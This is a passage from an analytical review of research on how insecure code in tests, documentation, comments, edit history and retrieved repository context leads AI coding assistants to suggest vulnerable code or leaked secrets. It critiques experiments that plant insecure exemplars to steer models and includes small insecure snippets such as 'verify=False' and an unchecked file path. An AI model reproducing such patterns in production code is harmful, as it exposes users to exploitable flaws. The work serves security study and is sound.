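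At release, GitHub's AI-based detector for passwords without a recognisable format skipped code files in several common languages if the path contained "test", "mock" or "spec", according to GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024). GitHub wanted fewer false positives and fewer alerts about passwords that exist only for tests. GitHub's engineering post *Finding leaked passwords with AI* gives the cost of computing as a further reason, because the service scans a repository's entire history as well as new changes.

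| Scanner | Test files by default | Documentation by default |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Skips `test/`, `tests/`, `testsuite/` and Go files ending in `_test.go` | No documentation folder on the ignore list |
| SymfonyInsight | Skips folders for tests, specifications and fixtures | No documentation folder on the ignore list |
| GitHub code scanning | Labels the alert "Test" | Labels the alert "Documentation" |
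| GitHub password detection, as of October 2024 | Skips code files with "test", "mock" or "spec" in the path | No exclusion for documentation |

In `parceltrack`, the October 2024 rules would have skipped a password in `tests/helpers.py` but not the one in the README. GitHub could have raised an alert for the README password only after it was pushed, because push protection, which blocks credentials before they reach GitHub, didn't cover this kind of password. Owners can also switch off alerts for a whole folder. GitHub's *exclude folders and files* includes a sample configuration, offered as a template, that closes every secret-scanning alert under `docs/`.

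The defaults are reasonable for finding weaknesses that an attacker can reach, because a long list of warnings about harmless test helpers would make the important ones hard to find. But the tools that assemble a model's context choose files by other rules, so the `parceltrack` helper could be missing from every security report the team reads and still be the top result in a search for code that calls `requests.get`.

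If a model copies `verify=False` into `src/client.py`, Semgrep will check the copy because that file is outside the test folder. The team may then fix the client without realizing that the line came from the helper. The helper would still contain the setting, so a model can copy it again the next time someone requests similar code.

A team can make Semgrep scan its tests by adding its own ignore file, which replaces the default list. The team then has to decide how to handle many warnings about code that is safe where it runs.

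### What developers notice and what they check

Human reviewers have little reason to reject the `parceltrack` helper either, so the next person who could stop the pattern is the developer who sees it suggested for product code.

Lyu and colleagues surveyed developers about this later stage, asking what they noticed in next-edit suggestions and how they checked them. The survey drew 385 responses, 241 of them from professional developers. The researchers removed responses from people who had failed an attention check and analyzed the remaining 269. About 173 of these (64.4%) came from professionals, and the rest came from students and hobbyists. The survey's percentages describe all 269 respondents.

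| Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Had noticed insecure suggestions | 81.1% | 218 |
| Had seen test data, such as fixed keys, suggested for production | 62.4% | 168 |
| Always reviewed suggestions thoroughly | 28.6% | 77 |
| Only skimmed suggestions or rarely examined them | 32.0% | 86 |
| Relied only on running the usual tests | 14.9% | 40 |
| Explicitly checked security | 12.3% | 33 |

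The second row is the most useful here because it concerns material from tests. It suggests that many developers have seen test data move into product code outside laboratory set-ups. However, respondents had to judge for themselves whether a suggested value came from a test. Someone who sees `password="test123"` in a suggestion may reasonably think it did, but the model could have produced the same string from its training.

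Their checking habits would do little to stop a copied weakness. Of the respondents, 57.2% prioritized whether the code worked, and 55.0% accepted suggestions because the code looked "clean". The copied `verify=False` in `parceltrack` would meet both criteria and also get past those who only run the tests.

About a third of the respondents worked in cyber security, which makes the low figure for security checks more striking. Most respondents came from one large technology company and the rest through a single American university, so other developers may behave differently. People also tend to describe their own habits as better than they are.

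Less experienced developers seemed less likely to report seeing sensitive test data suggested for production. Of the 37.5% of respondents who said they had never seen this, 60% had little professional experience, compared with 36.4% of all respondents. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that junior developers fail to recognise the problem. They may be right, but junior developers may also work on smaller projects with less test data to leak, and the researchers did not check respondents' answers against the code they had seen.

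For the same reason, the 81.1% is not a rate of insecure suggestions. A developer who noticed one insecure suggestion in a year counts the same as a developer who noticed ten in a day. Lyu and colleagues say that the survey does not measure how common each risk is.

### The Copilot demonstration

In *Copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities in your projects*, Degges (2024) asked GitHub Copilot for a database query that would match a user's input against product names or descriptions. Copilot suggested a query with named parameters, which prevent SQL injection by keeping the input separate from the command. Degges then put a vulnerable query into a file in a neighbouring editor tab and repeated the request. This time Copilot suggested a query that inserted the user's input directly into the command.

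The second suggestion is what we would expect if Copilot had copied the new query, but Degges describes only one answer before the change and one after it. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so Copilot might have produced both the secure and insecure versions without any change to the tab. To rule that out, he would have needed to repeat each request many times. He would also have needed to try a secure query in the neighbouring tab, to see whether the query's insecurity mattered or whether any new query would have changed the style of the answer. The inserted query was ordinary product code, so the demonstration doesn't show how Copilot treats a test or a README.

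Degges worked for Snyk, which sells security scanners, and the post recommends scanning and names Snyk's product. It also says that the average commercial project has 40 vulnerabilities in the code its own developers wrote, with hardcoded credentials among the most common types. The post doesn't explain how Snyk arrived at that number or how many of the vulnerabilities were in tests.

A spokesperson for GitHub, which sells Copilot, replied in TechTarget's *GitHub Copilot replicating vulnerabilities, insecure code* that the tool had a filter to block common insecure patterns, including SQL injection and hardcoded credentials. The spokesperson said GitHub could not guarantee that every suggestion was free of bugs, and that developers should take the same care with a suggestion as with code they paste from a neighbouring file. The statement did not address the demonstration. TechTarget reported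 that GitHub had launched a new version of its filtering a week before Snyk published the post, so the result may be poor evidence of how Copilot behaved even a few months later, let alone today.

Reports like this one can't show how often Copilot follows a bad example, because people don't post about the times it ignored one. GitHub pays researchers who find security flaws in its products, but its rules exclude insecure code that Copilot suggests and any suggested strings that look like access keys. It invites people to email examples of vulnerable suggestions instead. The company's reasoning is that Copilot proposes code and the developer decides whether to accept it. The exclusion gives researchers less incentive to document these cases, so the lack of published incidents is weak evidence that they are rare.

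### The reports from Cursor users

In the Cursor incident, the editor suggested a secret key from a file that a developer had briefly opened. The source of that suggestion is easier to identify than in the Copilot demonstration because a long random key, unlike a vulnerable query, can be traced to the file it came from if it had never been public.

The original reports don't fully match Lyu and colleagues' summary. In the opening post of one forum thread they cite, *BIG SECURITY RISK! .cursorignore doesn't seem to work*, a user describes sending an unrelated chat question and only then noticing that an open `.env` file, where projects usually keep live credentials, had gone to the model with it. The user doesn't mention a later suggestion that contained the key.

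Another thread, *cursorignore not being used*, has a closer match. A user called xoel reported that credentials from an ignored file still seemed to reach the chat. Someone else then wrote that Cursor had completed a secret value into a file and that they had almost committed it. The second user thought Cursor was still using an old index, because the problem continued until they restarted the editor. A Cursor employee explained that the index updated about every ten minutes, but that the completion feature was separate and ran on any open file unless the user had disabled it for that file's language. Either mechanism could have supplied the value, and the user posted no record of what the model had received.

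Cursor later extended `.cursorignore` to cover requests to the model as well as indexing. In January 2026, users in the thread *Security Concern* were still discussing whether an agent could read ignored files that were open in a tab. One of them had found that their ignore file had become empty. User reports can therefore be misleading, since an editor can seem to ignore a setting that is no longer there.

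These reports involve `.env` files, which teams normally keep out of the repository because the credentials in them are real. None involves an insecure example in a merged file. The reports are evidence only of how an open file's contents can reach the model, and the contents of an open test fixture could reach it the same way.

Developers' machines hold many credentials that could spread this way. In late 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2 attack spread through malicious software packages and collected credentials from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian examined the data from 6,943 machines, more than half of which were automated build servers, and found 33,185 different credentials. Each one that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including editor settings and files that tools had saved for later use.

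### Credentials in commits made with Claude Code

The largest set of figures on AI-assisted code also comes from GitGuardian. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can include a line naming Claude as co-author, which GitGuardian used to identify them. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of these commits leaked a credential in 2025, compared with an average of 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub.

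The exact figures are doubtful. Dividing the 28.65 million credentials by the year's 1.94 billion public commits gives 1.5%, so the average probably counts credentials per hundred commits, not the share of commits that contain one. Claude Code's average of 32 credentials per 1,000 commits for the year also conflicts with GitGuardian's own monthly data, in which the highest rate was 31 per 1,000, in August. A separate calculation does support the general claim of a doubled rate, since Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of the commits that GitGuardian scanned but 0.9% of the leaks.

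By December, the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000 commits, about the same as for commits without AI assistance. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But the decline seems to have begun earlier, and the company acknowledges that changes in how people used the tool may have contributed.

Commit size may explain part of the difference earlier in the year. From April, commits made with Claude Code were about twice as long on average, although GitGuardian says the gap had closed by the end of the year. A commit that long has roughly twice as many places for a credential, so the number of leaks per line may have been close to normal. The projects may also have differed. Someone building a first application around several online services has more keys to leak than someone fixing a mature library.

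The data also don't show who wrote the credential. A person makes the final commit, and GitGuardian stresses that developers can ignore a tool's warnings or tell it to include a key. In any of these commits, Claude Code may have copied a key from a fixture, followed a setup guide that puts keys in the configuration, or used one that the developer had pasted into the chat. The developer may also have typed it by hand before asking for help with something else. A public commit records the finished change and, at most, the name of the tool, but not what the model had in its context.

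## Experiments on code completion with insecure code nearby

In an experiment, researchers choose what goes into the model's context, so they know what it contained. The best-known early work of this kind tested GitHub Copilot during its technical preview.

### The first Copilot experiments

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 programming tasks for *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), each of which gave Copilot a chance to introduce a serious weakness from MITRE's "Top 25" list. Examples in a Communications of the ACM summary include trimming spaces from text and checking that a position lies inside an array before reading from it. The researchers checked the results with CodeQL and by hand. Copilot produced 1,692 programs, and 40% were vulnerable, according to NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code*.

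The 40% figure, which later papers often quote, is an average over tasks that the researchers chose for their security risk. Most of those tasks did not vary the surrounding code, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of insecure code nearby.

A smaller comparison in the same study is more relevant. The researchers varied the prompt for one task, a database query in Python. In two versions they added another database function, which was secure in one and open to SQL injection in the other. Copilot's completions tended to match the added function, whether it was secure or vulnerable. GitGuardian's *crappy code crappy copilot*, a report on a conference talk by two of the researchers, also covers the work.

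This result is consistent with local copying, because the added function did the same kind of job as the code Copilot had to write. But it comes from one task and one type of weakness, and Copilot has changed a great deal since. Huang and colleagues cite a replication in which the share of vulnerable Python suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25% in later versions of Copilot.

### Defective code in comments

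Huang and colleagues ran a far larger comparison, using 1,000 Python files in which CodeQL had found a defect. They cut out the defective lines, put them in a comment near the gap, and asked a coding tool to fill the gap. They then ran CodeQL again to see whether the original defect had returned. In `parceltrack`, this would mean removing the live request from the client, leaving the old `verify=False` line in a comment nearby, and checking whether the tool writes `verify=False` again.

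The comment could go in any of eleven positions, from eight lines above the gap to three lines below it. The researchers tested GitHub Copilot and the editor Cursor, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so the results are for tools that are now some generations old. No other file was open in the editor, so outside code could not influence the results.

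There were two controls. In one, the file had a gap but no inserted comment. In the other, the comment contained a random piece of code of the same length with no defect.

The next table gives the share of completions that contained the original defect. The averages across positions are based on the paper's counts of 1,000 completions per position.

| Tool and model | No inserted comment | Defective comment above the gap | Defective comment below the gap | All eleven positions | All positions, half the snippet |
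|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 39.4% | 44.0% | 59.8% | 48.3% | 43.2% |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 44.8% | 64.6% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 53.1% | 53.9% | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.9% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 71.7% | 69.5% |

The defective comments raised the defect rate by 9 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the tool and model. The figure of "up to 58.17 percent" in the paper's abstract is the largest relative increase, not a defect rate. It comes from Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reproduced the defect in 416 of 1,000 cases without a comment and in 658 with a defective comment three lines below the gap, a rise of 24 percentage points.

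Even without the comment, the tools restored the original defect in about 40% to 60% of cases. This baseline was probably high because a programmer had written the defect in every file chosen, and the rest of the file still suited the defective version.

With both models, Copilot was much more sensitive to a comment below the gap than to one above it. Cursor showed no such pattern. Huang and colleagues suspect the cause is Copilot's fill-in-the-middle method, which includes the text after the gap in the prompt, but they could not inspect either product. In everyday use, old code usually sits above the live version. Weighting the positions by how often the researchers found old code in each would reduce Copilot's average rise from 9 points to between 5 and 6.

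Chance could also account for some of the smaller differences. All eleven positions are compared with the same 1,000 baseline completions, so an unusually low baseline would make every position look harmful. That could contribute to Copilot's rise of 3 to 5 points when the comment was above the gap, but it can't explain the rise of more than 20 points when the comment was below it.

Random comments led to fewer defects than defective comments did. In Copilot, random comments above the gap barely changed the defect rate. In the other conditions they often changed it, so some of the effect comes from having any extra code nearby.

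The random comments don't rule out another explanation for the rise in the table. The defective comment is the original code for that exact gap, so it also shows the model which function to call and what to pass to it. Without the comment, the model might write something quite different and avoid the original defect by accident. The rise therefore combines the effect of the defect with the effect of a useful hint. A corrected version of the same lines would have been a better control, because it would have given the model the same information about the task without the defect.

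CodeQL also checked only for the defect the researchers had removed. The study doesn't report whether the completed programs worked or contained new weaknesses.

Only 207 of the 1,000 defect samples were security vulnerabilities, covering 17 types in MITRE's catalogue. With the defective comment present, the tools reproduced vulnerabilities less often than modularity problems, the category with the highest rates. Huang and colleagues suggest that model developers may have trained their models to avoid the most serious flaws. The average rise of 9 to 13 points covers all the defects, so it does not measure the increase in vulnerable code and could overstate it.

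The study did not separate test files from product files either. Its relevance to documentation is indirect. The tools followed comments even though comments never run, so code doesn't have to run to influence a completion. The same may be true of usage examples in a README, which don't run as part of the product.

### What half a snippet shows

To find out whether the tools were copying, Huang and colleagues removed the second half of the characters in each defective comment and repeated the test. The defect rate stayed above the baseline in every position for every tool and model. In Copilot, the average rise shrank to 4 points with GPT-4o and 6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Cursor, it was 14 points with GPT-4o, slightly more than with the whole snippet, and 11 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

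The researchers conclude that the tools reason from the fragment to the complete defect rather than simply copying the comment. The tools clearly wrote more than they were shown, but this doesn't require much reasoning. In the paper's example, the defective code wraps a network connection with `ssl.wrap_socket` and leaves out the protocol version, which can allow an outdated and insecure one. The first half of the snippet already includes the call to `ssl.wrap_socket`, so a model can reproduce the defect just by copying the call and finishing it in the usual way, without the protocol version.

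The same would happen with other weaknesses that consist of leaving something out. With `verify=False`, the insecure part is at the end of the line, and cutting the line in half would probably remove it:

```python
# response = requests.get(ur
```

If a model then wrote `verify=False`, the weakness would have come from its training or from other code in the file. The paper's averages don't distinguish these cases, so they can't show how often the tools added a weakness that the fragment no longer contained.

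Small layout changes also had some effect. Copilot reproduced the defect more often when blank lines separated the comment from the surrounding code, while Cursor's results varied with the model. Warning labels around the comment and an instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect.

### Insecure tests and production code

Lyu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the situation in `parceltrack`, where the insecure code is in the test suite and the developer is editing a production file. This experiment is one of twelve scenarios in their study of next-edit tools.

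The researchers collected insecure patterns by running CodeQL on the top 1,000 Java repositories on GitHub. In each context scenario, they removed an insecure piece of code and left a safe but incomplete version at the cursor. They then placed an insecure pattern or a secret in one other part of the context. Each test case came from a different project so that no single coding style would dominate.

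To test Zeta, the open model behind the Zed editor, the researchers rebuilt the editor's prompt offline and ran each of ten test cases ten times, for 100 suggestions per context scenario. To test the products Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed, they opened each project, carried out the developer's steps by hand and recorded one suggestion for each of ten test cases.

The test-suite scenario used path traversal, a weakness in which a program builds a file path from someone's input without checking it. A version for `parceltrack` might start with this helper:

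```python
# tests/test_labels.py
def read_label(name):
    return open("tests/data/" + name).read()
```

The helper is harmless in a test, where the developer chooses every file name. If the production client uses the same pattern for file names from the web, an attacker can request `../../settings.py` and read a file outside the intended folder.

Zeta used the unsafe pattern in all 100 runs, and Cursor, Copilot, Trae and Zed each did so in all ten cases. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to distinguish test code from production code.

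The tools did not prevent insecure production code in this scenario, but the result is weaker evidence about the test file's influence. The study reports no run in which the tools edited the same production file with a secure test or with no test. Path traversal is easy to introduce by omission because the shortest code that opens a file doesn't check the path. If the tools would omit the check in nine cases out of ten without the insecure test, the test could have added at most one case in ten. A rate of 100% also cannot show whether the insecure test affects one tool less than another.

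The researchers could prepare the project, but they couldn't confirm that the commercial editors sent the test code to the model, because the way these editors assemble their prompts isn't public. Some of the insecure suggestions in Cursor or Trae may therefore have come from a prompt that contained no test code. This doubt doesn't apply to the Zeta runs, because the researchers wrote the prompt themselves.

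The sample is also effectively only ten cases, because ten runs of one test case mostly show how consistently the model answers that case. If those ten cases were a random sample, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true rate of about 70%. They were not chosen at random, and Lyu and colleagues say that their rates describe failures in situations built to trigger them and don't estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary work.

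A useful follow-up would keep the production file fixed and vary only the helper. It would include a secure helper, no helper, and the same insecure helper under `src/` instead of `tests/`. Comparing the insecure helper with the secure one would measure how much the insecure pattern spreads to the model's code, and comparing the two folders would show whether the model gives less weight to code it recognises as a test.

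### Viewed secrets, recent edits and undone edits

The other context scenarios use the same procedure, each with a different weakness. The table gives the share of insecure suggestions, out of 100 for Zeta and out of ten for each editor.

| Scenario | Weakness | Zeta | Cursor | Copilot | Trae | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insecure example in the context | Weak cryptography | 90% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
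| Secret in a recently viewed file | Exposed secret | 70% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Insecure query in recent edits | SQL injection | 33% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Password typed and then undone | Hardcoded credential | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Insecure helper in the current file | Unsafe deserialization | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure pattern in the test suite | Path traversal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

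The viewed-secret scenario gives the clearest evidence that the model copied material from the context into new code. The researchers put a secret, such as an access key, in a configuration file that the developer had only looked at, and left secrets out of the file being edited. They counted a suggestion as insecure if it contained the secret. A model is very unlikely to guess a long key, so this scenario hardly needs a control without the viewed file.

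Lyu and colleagues later describe these results as secrets leaking from a "testing environment" into production suggestions. The set-up they describe used a configuration file, so the 70% to 90% in the table are not rates for test fixtures. Values from a fixture that a developer had just opened could leak in the same way, although a guessable value such as `parcel123` would be harder to trace.

In the edit-history scenario, the developer's recent edits contained a query open to SQL injection, while the code around the cursor used safe, parameterized queries. Cursor, Copilot and Trae each followed the insecure edit in seven or eight of ten cases. Zeta did so in 33 of 100 runs, and Zed in none of ten.

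Local copying doesn't predict the result in this case, because both examples match the new code. The result depends on how much weight the tool or model gives to each. Next-edit tools use recent changes to infer what the developer wants, which may explain why three of them usually followed the edit history rather than the code on the screen. If a developer has just updated an insecure test helper, these tools could favor its pattern for the same reason.

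The difference between Zeta and Zed is unexpected, because Zed uses Zeta. The two also differ in the cryptography scenario, where Zeta's rate was 90% and Zed's was 50%. The rebuilt prompts may not match what the editor sends, or the editor may process the suggestions differently. With only ten cases per scenario, the differences could also be due to chance. Whatever the cause, the offline rates may not match those in the product.

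For the undo scenario, the researchers simulated a developer who typed a fixed password and immediately removed it. The tools suggested it again in 70% to 100% of cases. These tools record undone text, so the password was still in the edit history. Developers are likely to retype something they just wrote, and the history doesn't show why they removed it. People undo edits for many reasons, most of them unrelated to security.

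The insecure helper in the current file wrapped an unsafe deserialization method. Deserialization turns stored data back into live objects, and doing it unsafely can let an attacker run code. Zeta then used the unsafe method directly in new code in 80 of 100 runs, and the editors did so in every case. The helper was very close to the cursor and did a similar job to the new code, so we would expect a strong effect if the tools copy nearby code.

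Each scenario has its own type of weakness, so comparing two rows of the table does not measure the effect of the context. The cryptography row has no insecure example, but it can't serve as the baseline for path traversal or SQL injection. Lyu and colleagues report a 78.83% vulnerability rate for Zeta "when exposed to contaminated contexts", but that average includes the cryptography scenario, which had no contaminated context. The other five rows average 76.6%, which is lower than the 90% for cryptography.

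The pattern is reversed for the four editors, which averaged 84.5% across the contaminated scenarios and 57.5% for cryptography. The researchers infer that better models have reduced the weaknesses that come from training but offer no protection against bad context. The editors did write more secure cryptography than Zeta, but showing that they have no protection against bad context would require testing the same weakness with and without the insecure example.

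The remaining six scenarios concern sequences of edits, and one of them shows that a tool can introduce a weakness by repeating a secure example on different data. A developer adds a line that logs a harmless variable, in code that also handles sensitive ones such as passwords. Zeta then suggested logging the sensitive variable in 82 of 100 runs. Cursor and Trae each did so in all ten cases, Zed in eight and Copilot in seven.

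Similarly, when the developer made a public Java method callable from the web, the tools suggested doing the same to private, sensitive methods in 90% of Zeta runs and 70% to 100% of cases in the editors. When the developer replaced one XML parser with another, the tools often left out the settings that make the new parser safe. Zeta omitted them in 46.39% of 3,000 runs, and the editors in four to eight of ten cases.

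The last three scenarios involve repairing or writing SQL queries over several steps. Tools jumped past other vulnerable queries, stopped before a repair was complete, or suggested an insecure query after a series of good ones. The paper reports that this insecure suggestion was "accepted" in 69% of Zeta runs, but the researchers simulated the developer, so the figure measures how often the model offered insecure code, not how often people would accept it.

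### A secure project and an insecure one

Most of these experiments place one bad pattern at a chosen spot, but developers more often have to decide whether to use a coding tool in a project that is untidy throughout. *Do AI Coding Assistants Make Bad Coders Worse?* (Hannaford, 2025), a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, compared Copilot's output in a project that followed secure coding practices with its output in one that had known vulnerabilities. The aim was to find out whether Copilot would continue poor practices or adapt to better ones. Hannaford advises developers to write prompts carefully and to give projects a secure structure from the start.

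Comparing whole projects is closer to everyday use, but it can't by itself show whether a model writes insecure code because it copies nearby lines or because it infers that the author is careless. An insecure project contains more bad lines to copy and more signs of carelessness.

Comparing two projects also does not isolate the effect of tests or documentation. A project with vulnerabilities in its product code may have tests that were written just as carelessly, so a team could not tell from the overall result whether cleaning up the tests alone would help.

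### When the vulnerable example made little difference

Wu and colleagues' result seems to contradict the others. They drew 200 functions, covering 75 types of weakness, from BigVul, a collection of real C and C++ vulnerabilities that has each function before and after its repair. They showed a model either the vulnerable or the patched version and asked it to write a new function. They then asked a language model whether the new function had the same type of weakness as the original.

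| Model | After the patched version | After the vulnerable version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | +1.0 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.5% | 48.0% | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | +3.0 |
| Average | 45.4% | 48.7% | +3.3 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn vulnerabilities from a single example in the context and that secure examples did not help either. They call this encouraging for products that encounter untrusted code.

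The simplest explanation is that the main prompt required the model to solve a different problem in a different domain, use different names and not copy the logic, while keeping the same programming style. This removes most of what a model could copy locally. If the original function did not check the length of a network message, and the new one calculates a bank balance, there may be no place for the same mistake. In the experiments of Pearce and Huang and their colleagues, where the new code had to do the same kind of job as the example, the example did make a difference.

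This test provides little support for author inference, but it isn't a demanding test of the idea. The two versions of a function usually have the same author and style, and may differ by a single missing check, so a model that inferred the author's general care would have almost the same evidence in both conditions.

The researchers also tried three other prompts. One asked for a similar function that followed the same implementation patterns, another told the model to use the "EXACT SAME coding patterns", including the approach to error handling "or lack thereof", and the third asked for different but related functionality. They report consistent results across all three. This consistency is harder to explain by local copying, because the second prompt comes close to telling the model to repeat a missing check.

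The scoring method may have hidden an effect. The judge received the name of the weakness and the new function, and checked whether the function had that weakness. It flagged close to half of the functions, even after a patched example, and for some types of weakness the reported rate was 100%. That seems high for functions that were supposed to solve unrelated problems. In the same paper's test of the same six models as vulnerability detectors on BigVul code, their F1 scores were between 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

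An unreliable judge makes two groups look more alike than they are:

observed difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge recognises 70% of real weaknesses but also wrongly reports a weakness in 40% of secure functions. A true difference of 10 points would then appear as 3 points, about the size of the average in the table. The judge's actual error rates can't be worked out from the study, so the small difference could reflect no effect or a moderate one.

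The sample size also limits the conclusion. With 200 functions in each group, a test of one model is likely to detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. Most of the rises Huang and colleagues found were smaller. All six models also did slightly worse after the vulnerable version. Together they had 584 reported weaknesses against 545, out of 1,200 in each condition. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but a small harmful effect remains possible.

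Wu and colleagues' table shows a rise in weaknesses of 3.3 percentage points, but the figures in their text imply a larger one. They report that an average of 47.8 weaknesses per model appeared only after the vulnerable version and 31.2 only after the patched version, which they describe as symmetrical. A net difference of 16.6 in 200 functions would be a rise of 8.3 points, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

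The finding that patched examples did not help is uncertain because the main comparison has no condition without an example. The 45.4% after patched code might be lower than the models' rate without an example, or the same. The Codex test with buggy exercises did include a condition without examples, and there the correct examples improved the code. BigVul's functions come from C and C++ projects, and the study doesn't treat tests or documentation separately, so its results don't show whether a team would gain anything by replacing an insecure test helper with a secure one.

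## Experiments on retrieved repository context

In most of the completion experiments, the researchers placed the insecure code by hand, and few of the experiments included a control that isolated its effect. Yu and colleagues used insecure code that already existed in real projects. They added one piece of it to an otherwise unchanged prompt and compared its effect with that of irrelevant code of the same length.

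### How CASE-Bench works

The CASE-Bench benchmark has 145 tasks based on 144 published vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. Ten security experts began with 1,236 vulnerability records and chose 236 candidates to rebuild. They rejected 92 of these, mostly because the old version no longer compiled, the exploit didn't work, or the vulnerable code was scattered.

In each task, the model rewrites the code that the fix later changed, typically about ten lines. It receives the rest of the file, a description of what the missing code should do, and the context under test. The description mentions no attack or defence, and the model is not told that the task concerns security. Because the repository dates from before the fix, other files may still contain the same weakness.

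The experts checked that the original vulnerable version and the patched version both passed the functional tests in each case, and that the exploit worked only on the vulnerable one. They also confirmed that code rejecting every request failed the functional tests, so a model can't score as secure by writing such code.

Two experts then marked the safeguards and insecure examples in each repository, and a third settled disagreements. They counted unguarded code as an insecure example only if it processed the same untrusted input as the missing code. They found insecure examples for 74 of the 145 tasks.

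### More working code, little more security

Six models attempted every task three times under each of 19 conditions. The table shows six of these conditions. ProCC-Multi and ClaudeCode-Ret are ordinary retrieval methods, designed to help a model write working code. The reference context relies on the experts' labels, which no real tool has in advance. It contains only the safeguards that the experts had marked and the path from the untrusted input to the dangerous operation.

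| Context added to the target file | Passed functional tests | Secure | Correct but exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| Files ranked by BM25, plus the README | 59.7% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| As much of the repository as fits in 128,000 tokens | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| ProCC-Multi | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| Reference context | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

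ProCC-Multi produced the most working code, 8.2 more pieces per 100 generations than using the target file alone, but 5.9 of those extra pieces were exploitable. ClaudeCode-Ret had the highest secure pass rate of the eleven ordinary methods, a gain of 3.7 points, but none of the eleven gains was statistically significant.

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 105 Java tasks. Retrieval helped models write working code but barely changed how secure it was. No model wrote code that was both correct and secure in more than 8% of the tasks, so bad context could not have lowered the score much.

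### Adding one insecure exemplar

These averages mix helpful and harmful context. To measure the effect of the harmful context, Yu and colleagues tested three of the six models on the 74 tasks that had an exemplar, inserting one exemplar at a random position in the context. As a control, they put irrelevant code of the same length in the same position.

Adding an insecure example to the reference context raised the share of correct but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context still contained the safeguard. Adding irrelevant code instead raised it by 0.6 points. When the best ordinary retrieval method chose the context, adding the insecure example raised the share by 4.8 points.

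The 6.3-point rise means that about six more generations in every 100 pass all the functional tests but are still vulnerable to the exploit. Subtracting the effect of irrelevant code leaves 5.7 points, or about one generation in 18. With ordinary retrieval, the rise is 4.8 points, or about one in 21. Each condition had 666 generations (74 tasks, three models, three attempts), so 6.3 points is about 42 generations. If the rate for these 74 tasks started near 37.5%, the rate with the reference context across the whole benchmark, one exemplar raised it to nearly 44%, a relative increase of about 17%.

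The smaller rise under ordinary retrieval may be partly due to insecure examples that were already in the context. ClaudeCode-Ret had retrieved one for 36% of the 74 tasks, and a second insecure example may add less than the first, as Bigelow and colleagues found with personas.

This is stronger evidence than the studies of nearby code provide, but using irrelevant code as the control has the same weakness as using random comments, as Huang and colleagues did. An exemplar can also show the model how to make the code work, which irrelevant code does not. Some of the additional exploitable code may therefore have replaced broken code rather than secure code.

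The size of the effect is also uncertain. The insertion test was not among the 18 comparisons that Yu and colleagues chose in advance to test for significance, so they treat 6.3 points as an estimate. The test also doesn't distinguish between copying nearby code and inferring something about its author.

### Why longer contexts did worse

If one exemplar does harm, a tool that retrieves more code could do more harm by retrieving more exemplars. Yu and colleagues varied the amount of context for several methods. With ReACC-Hybrid, which searches for similar code, the secure pass rate was 13.5% with the target file alone, 16.6% with 8,000 tokens of context, and 14.6% with 32,000. The share of contexts containing an exemplar rose from 41% at 8,000 tokens to 90% at 32,000.

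Those shares probably cover only the 74 tasks that have an exemplar to retrieve, since the paper's agent results give the same 41% for that group. The paper describes them as covering all 145 tasks, which can't be right because the other 71 have no exemplar.

The rise in exemplars and the fall in security are correlated, but a longer context also changes other things. For example, it can place a safeguard in the middle, where models are more likely to overlook it. In a separate test, placing a safeguard in the middle of the context lowered the secure pass rate by 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens and 5.9 points at 64,000. Chance could also produce a fall of two points. The insertion test changed only one piece of code, so neither the position of a safeguard nor a different selection of files can explain its result.

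Judging roughly from the insertion result, the exemplars could explain a little over half of the two-point decline. The extra context exposed another 49% of the 74 tasks to an exemplar. If each exposure raised the exploitable share by 4.8 points, the average would rise by about 2.4 points across the 74 tasks, or 1.2 across the whole benchmark. This estimate assumes that all the newly exploitable code would otherwise have been secure. Length alone probably explains little, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the exploitable share by at most 0.9 points.

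### Taking safeguards away

The opposite edit removes secure material. Yu and colleagues deleted one kind of safeguard at a time from the reference context:

| Safeguard removed | Fall in secure pass rate |
|---|---|
| Safe function provided by the project | 8.1 points |
| Code that validates input | 6.7 points |
| Rule defining what is allowed | 5.2 points |
| Condition that callers must meet | 3.9 points |

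Filling the gap with irrelevant code of the same length produced nearly the same falls, so the loss came mainly from the missing content. Of the secure code that was lost, 56% to 62% became exploitable and the rest stopped working. A project's safe function also shows a model how to complete the task, so removing it harms correctness as well as security.

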